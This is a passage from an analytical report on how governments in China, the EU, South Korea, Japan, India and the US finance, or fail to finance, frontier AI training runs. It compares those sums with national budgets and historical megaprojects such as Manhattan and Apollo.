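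Lending to technology companies overall did not jump after R1. Loans to small and medium-sized ones grew by 19.8% in 2025, to 3.63 trillion yuan, according to Finance News Network's *Chinese Banks Increase Funding for Tech Firms*. They had grown by about 21% in 2024. Banks also needed new borrowers, since property loans shrank by 1.6% in 2025. ICBC, the country's largest bank, increased its technology loans by 19.9% to 6 trillion yuan, according to People's Daily's *Trillions in credit flow to back quality growth*. In December 2026 the central bank's governor promised AI companies stronger and more varied financing, according to People's Daily's *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (2026).

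Local governments subsidise computing too. At a technology park near Beijing, the city offers companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, citing *The New York Times*. Nationally, China aims to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030 (China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026)). If the starting point is 2026, that is growth of 41% a year, while the cost of a frontier training run has been growing 2.4-fold a year.

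### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek long refused outside investors. It changed its mind in 2026 to pay for computing and better employee benefits, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* explains. State investors had a very small part in its first funding round and a much larger one in its second:

| | First round, mid-2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
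| Total raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share | 2% | 27% |
| State investors' money | about 1 billion yuan | about 28 billion yuan |

The shares come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in each round. Most of the state money in the second round came from state-owned companies, such as the insurer China Life and the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Registration records confirm that the two telecom companies invested, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

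The national fund's influence was out of proportion to the money it invested. Every outside investor in the first round except the fund had to accept a five-year lock-up and give up voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

R1's success probably explains much of these investors' interest, but not the timing of their investment 21 months later, since Liang decided when to accept their money. DeepSeek also doubled the size of the second round partway through because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. The state investors' 28 billion yuan, about $4.3 billion, could pay for a frontier training run at 2026 prices if DeepSeek could get enough chips.

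### What other governments pay for

Outside China, governments have mostly announced programmes that are small beside a laboratory's computing bill. The figures for Korea, Japan and India are those announced when each programme began:

| Programme | Public money | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | up to €10 billion | Computing time in up to seven new data centres |
| South Korea's national models (August 2025) | about 530 billion won ($380 million) | Chips, data and staff for five competing teams |
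| Japan's national model (December 2025) | about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years | A new company's large general-purpose model |
| IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years | Subsidised computing, models and start-ups |
| US Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | AI for scientific research |

The European Union comes closest to building machines for frontier training. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and that private investors are supposed to add €20 billion to €10 billion of public money. The European Commission had first planned to provide €20 billion itself, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

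Stan reported that only about €1 billion was committed, which matches the terms of the call. In the first phase, the EU would contribute at most €100 million to each of four projects and €200 million to each of three larger ones, for a total of €1 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). The second phase would add up to €4 billion, and national governments would provide the rest. Most of the public money should come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026)).

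By late October 2026 nobody had submitted a bid for the EU's AI gigafactories, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Bidders often wait for the deadline, and 77 groups had expressed interest earlier, so the absence of bids doesn't show a lack of interest. The responsible commissioner said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. The deadline has since moved to 30 December for the larger projects (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*) and to 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones.

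**South Korea, Japan and India** want models of their own. South Korea asked its five teams to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign models and planned to eliminate the weakest teams over time. Even a team that meets this target will be slightly behind the frontier. Only Japan's programme has a yearly budget, about $1.3 billion, that could plausibly cover a frontier training run, and the company developing the model must also pay for staff and experiments.

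Under India's programme, the government chose a start-up, Sarvam, in April 2025 to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, six times what DeepSeek needed for V3's final run. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, they would be worth $36 million, close to the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run.

The Genesis Mission began in November 2025 with comparisons to the Manhattan Project. About 15 US agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. So AI laboratories and their suppliers are contributing to the government's programme, which does little to pay for their own training.

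Most of the work applies AI to science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The department gave 12 of the larger ones $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, in fields such as fusion, geothermal energy and microchip design (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*).

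Some of the $5 billion may not be new money. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes a Yale biologist who lost one federal grant and then won another by applying to Genesis with an AI project. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead give Genesis up to about $468 million. That is less than 1% of the department's total under the draft, which Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House* puts at $54.2 billion.

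### The "backstop" dispute

A government can support training without paying for it, by promising to repay a company's lenders if the company can't. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. OpenAI was then planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and its revenue was around $20 billion a year.

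The reaction was hostile. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, promised there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any laboratory that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. Critics then pointed to a letter of 27 October in which OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. OpenAI also proposed in the letter grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers that supply the AI industry.

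A guarantee can change an investor's decision without any news about what models can do. In the earlier example, a $10 billion run with a $100 billion payoff needed a 10% chance of success. If the government covers $6 billion of the loss when the run fails, the investor gains $90 billion from success and loses only $4 billion from failure. The condition becomes

90p > 4(1 − p), or p > 4.3%

The outsider who saw a 5% chance would now pay for the run. At those odds, the taxpayer's expected cost is $5.7 billion (95% of $6 billion), but none of it is recorded as spending when the run begins.

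Governments have been more willing to finance AI's suppliers. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. That November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres. In December 2024 Canada went further and promised the laboratory Cohere up to C$240 million towards its computing.

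### Has a government funded a frontier run?

No government is publicly known to have paid for a training run that produced one of the world's most capable models, though governments have paid for large ones. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it trained with about 7 million chip-hours. At the rental rate used in the estimate for BLOOM, that would have cost around $12 million. Falcon was among the best open-weight models of its time but was weaker than GPT-4.

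State investors, including Gulf and Singaporean funds that invested in Anthropic, have bought shares in frontier laboratories, and some of that money may have gone into training. Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, mostly to develop military uses for their models. A secret government training run is possible, but the site would be hard to hide and the chips would probably come from suppliers that also serve the laboratories.

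### A frontier run beside a national budget

The table compares a $10 billion training run and a $100 billion programme with three countries' economies and annual defence budgets. It uses rounded GDP figures of $31 trillion for the United States, $20 trillion for China and $1.9 trillion for South Korea, and defence budgets of $1 trillion, $250 billion and $45 billion respectively. China's defence budget is the official figure for 2025, and outside estimates are higher.

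| Country | $10 billion run: share of GDP | Share of defence budget | $100 billion programme: share of GDP | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.03% | 1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| China | 0.05% | 4% | 0.5% | 40% |
| South Korea | 0.5% | 22% | 5.3% | 222% |

The United States or China could easily afford the run. South Korea could afford it only as a national priority, and would have to spread the programme over many years or share it with other countries.

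The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion today. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion today. Each took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share would now be $124 billion in the United States and $80 billion in China, but only $7.6 billion in South Korea. A mid-sized country could therefore match Apollo's peak share of GDP and still be unable to pay for a $10 billion training run each year.

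Four American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. That equals 2.3% of US GDP, almost six times the share that either project reached at its peak, although some of the money pays for things other than AI or for buildings abroad. A US government programme of $100 billion would add about 14% to the companies' total.

### Why money may not be enough

Chips are the most obvious limit. American export rules restrict which chips China can buy, and Huawei, its leading supplier of AI chips, can supply much less computing capacity than Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026). Larger subsidies can't quickly change that. The EU depends on the same American suppliers and signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give bidders access to the companies' hardware.

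The gigafactories may also be too small. Divided equally, €30 billion gives each site about €4.3 billion. That would buy roughly 100,000 chips if each cost $50,000 with servers and networking, as in the estimate for DeepSeek. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run of 2030 uses hardware worth $200 billion, and a single gigafactory would have about 2.5% of that.

Governments partly control the supply of electricity. They can approve power lines and sites faster, which may help a laboratory more than a grant would. But a public project needs the same transformers, turbines and builders as a private one.

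Governments also struggle to hire the staff they need. Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 a year at AI laboratories, while most US federal salaries can't exceed about $200,000. A government can avoid this problem by paying a company to do the work, but it then depends on people who may have better-paid projects to work on.

Procurement is slow because officials have to give every bidder a fair chance and account for public money. The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. If it signs contracts in early 2027 and the sites open 18 months later, the process will have taken about three and a half years. At the historical rate, the cost of a frontier run would grow roughly 20-fold in that time. For Genesis, the difficulty is that Congress decides its budget each year. In late November, the Energy Department was still operating at the previous year's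 level under a temporary law that expires on 11 December 2026. A laboratory could hardly sign a five-year computing contract on those terms.

### What information moves governments

The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that both secret and public information can lead to enormous spending. In October 1941 President Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him of a secret British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved a larger effort, and the public learned about it only in 1945.

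Apollo followed a very public demonstration, the flight on 12 April 1961 that made the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin the first person in space. Eight days later President Kennedy sent his vice-president a memo asking for a space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win, and on 25 May he asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. That request came 43 days after Gagarin's flight, almost the same as the time between Ke Jie's defeat and the completion of China's AI plan. But the Chinese plan was already being drafted when Ke Jie lost, whereas Kennedy's memo shows a change in what he wanted. NASA had also studied a Moon landing before Gagarin's flight, but President Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for it.

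Ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister praised DeepSeek and announced that India would build its own foundation model. DeepSeek may have made the project more urgent, but the government had already approved the IndiaAI Mission, which included money for such models, ten months earlier.

Governments also get information from other governments' plans. A briefing for senior Chinese officials, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, lists the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia among the countries with national AI strategies. An official can easily understand such a list without knowing much about neural networks. One government's announcement can therefore lead to another's, even if neither has learned anything new about what models can do.

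Intelligence agencies can learn about a foreign laboratory's chips or results in advance, and laboratories can show governments unreleased models. Classified briefings are the hardest source to assess, because historians usually see them only decades later. Public demonstrations may look more influential than they are because their dates are public.

Laboratories also lobby, and they have an interest in making both their models and their rivals sound impressive. But private access doesn't guarantee funding. Gil gave members of Congress demonstrations of the Genesis Mission's work and told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress, yet both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. The backstop dispute suggests that the size of a laboratory's plans can frighten politicians who would have to explain the cost to voters.

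The same news can lead to regulation instead of funding. In 2023, as ChatGPT spread, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked it, and the European Parliament added duties for developers of large general-purpose models to its draft AI law. Such measures can raise the cost of a training run or delay its revenue. In Davidson's model, impressive AI leads to faster investment, and regulation like this would weaken that effect.

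A government can also restrict a foreign AI app while supporting domestic models. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended because of how the company handled personal data. Six months later, the country's science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models.
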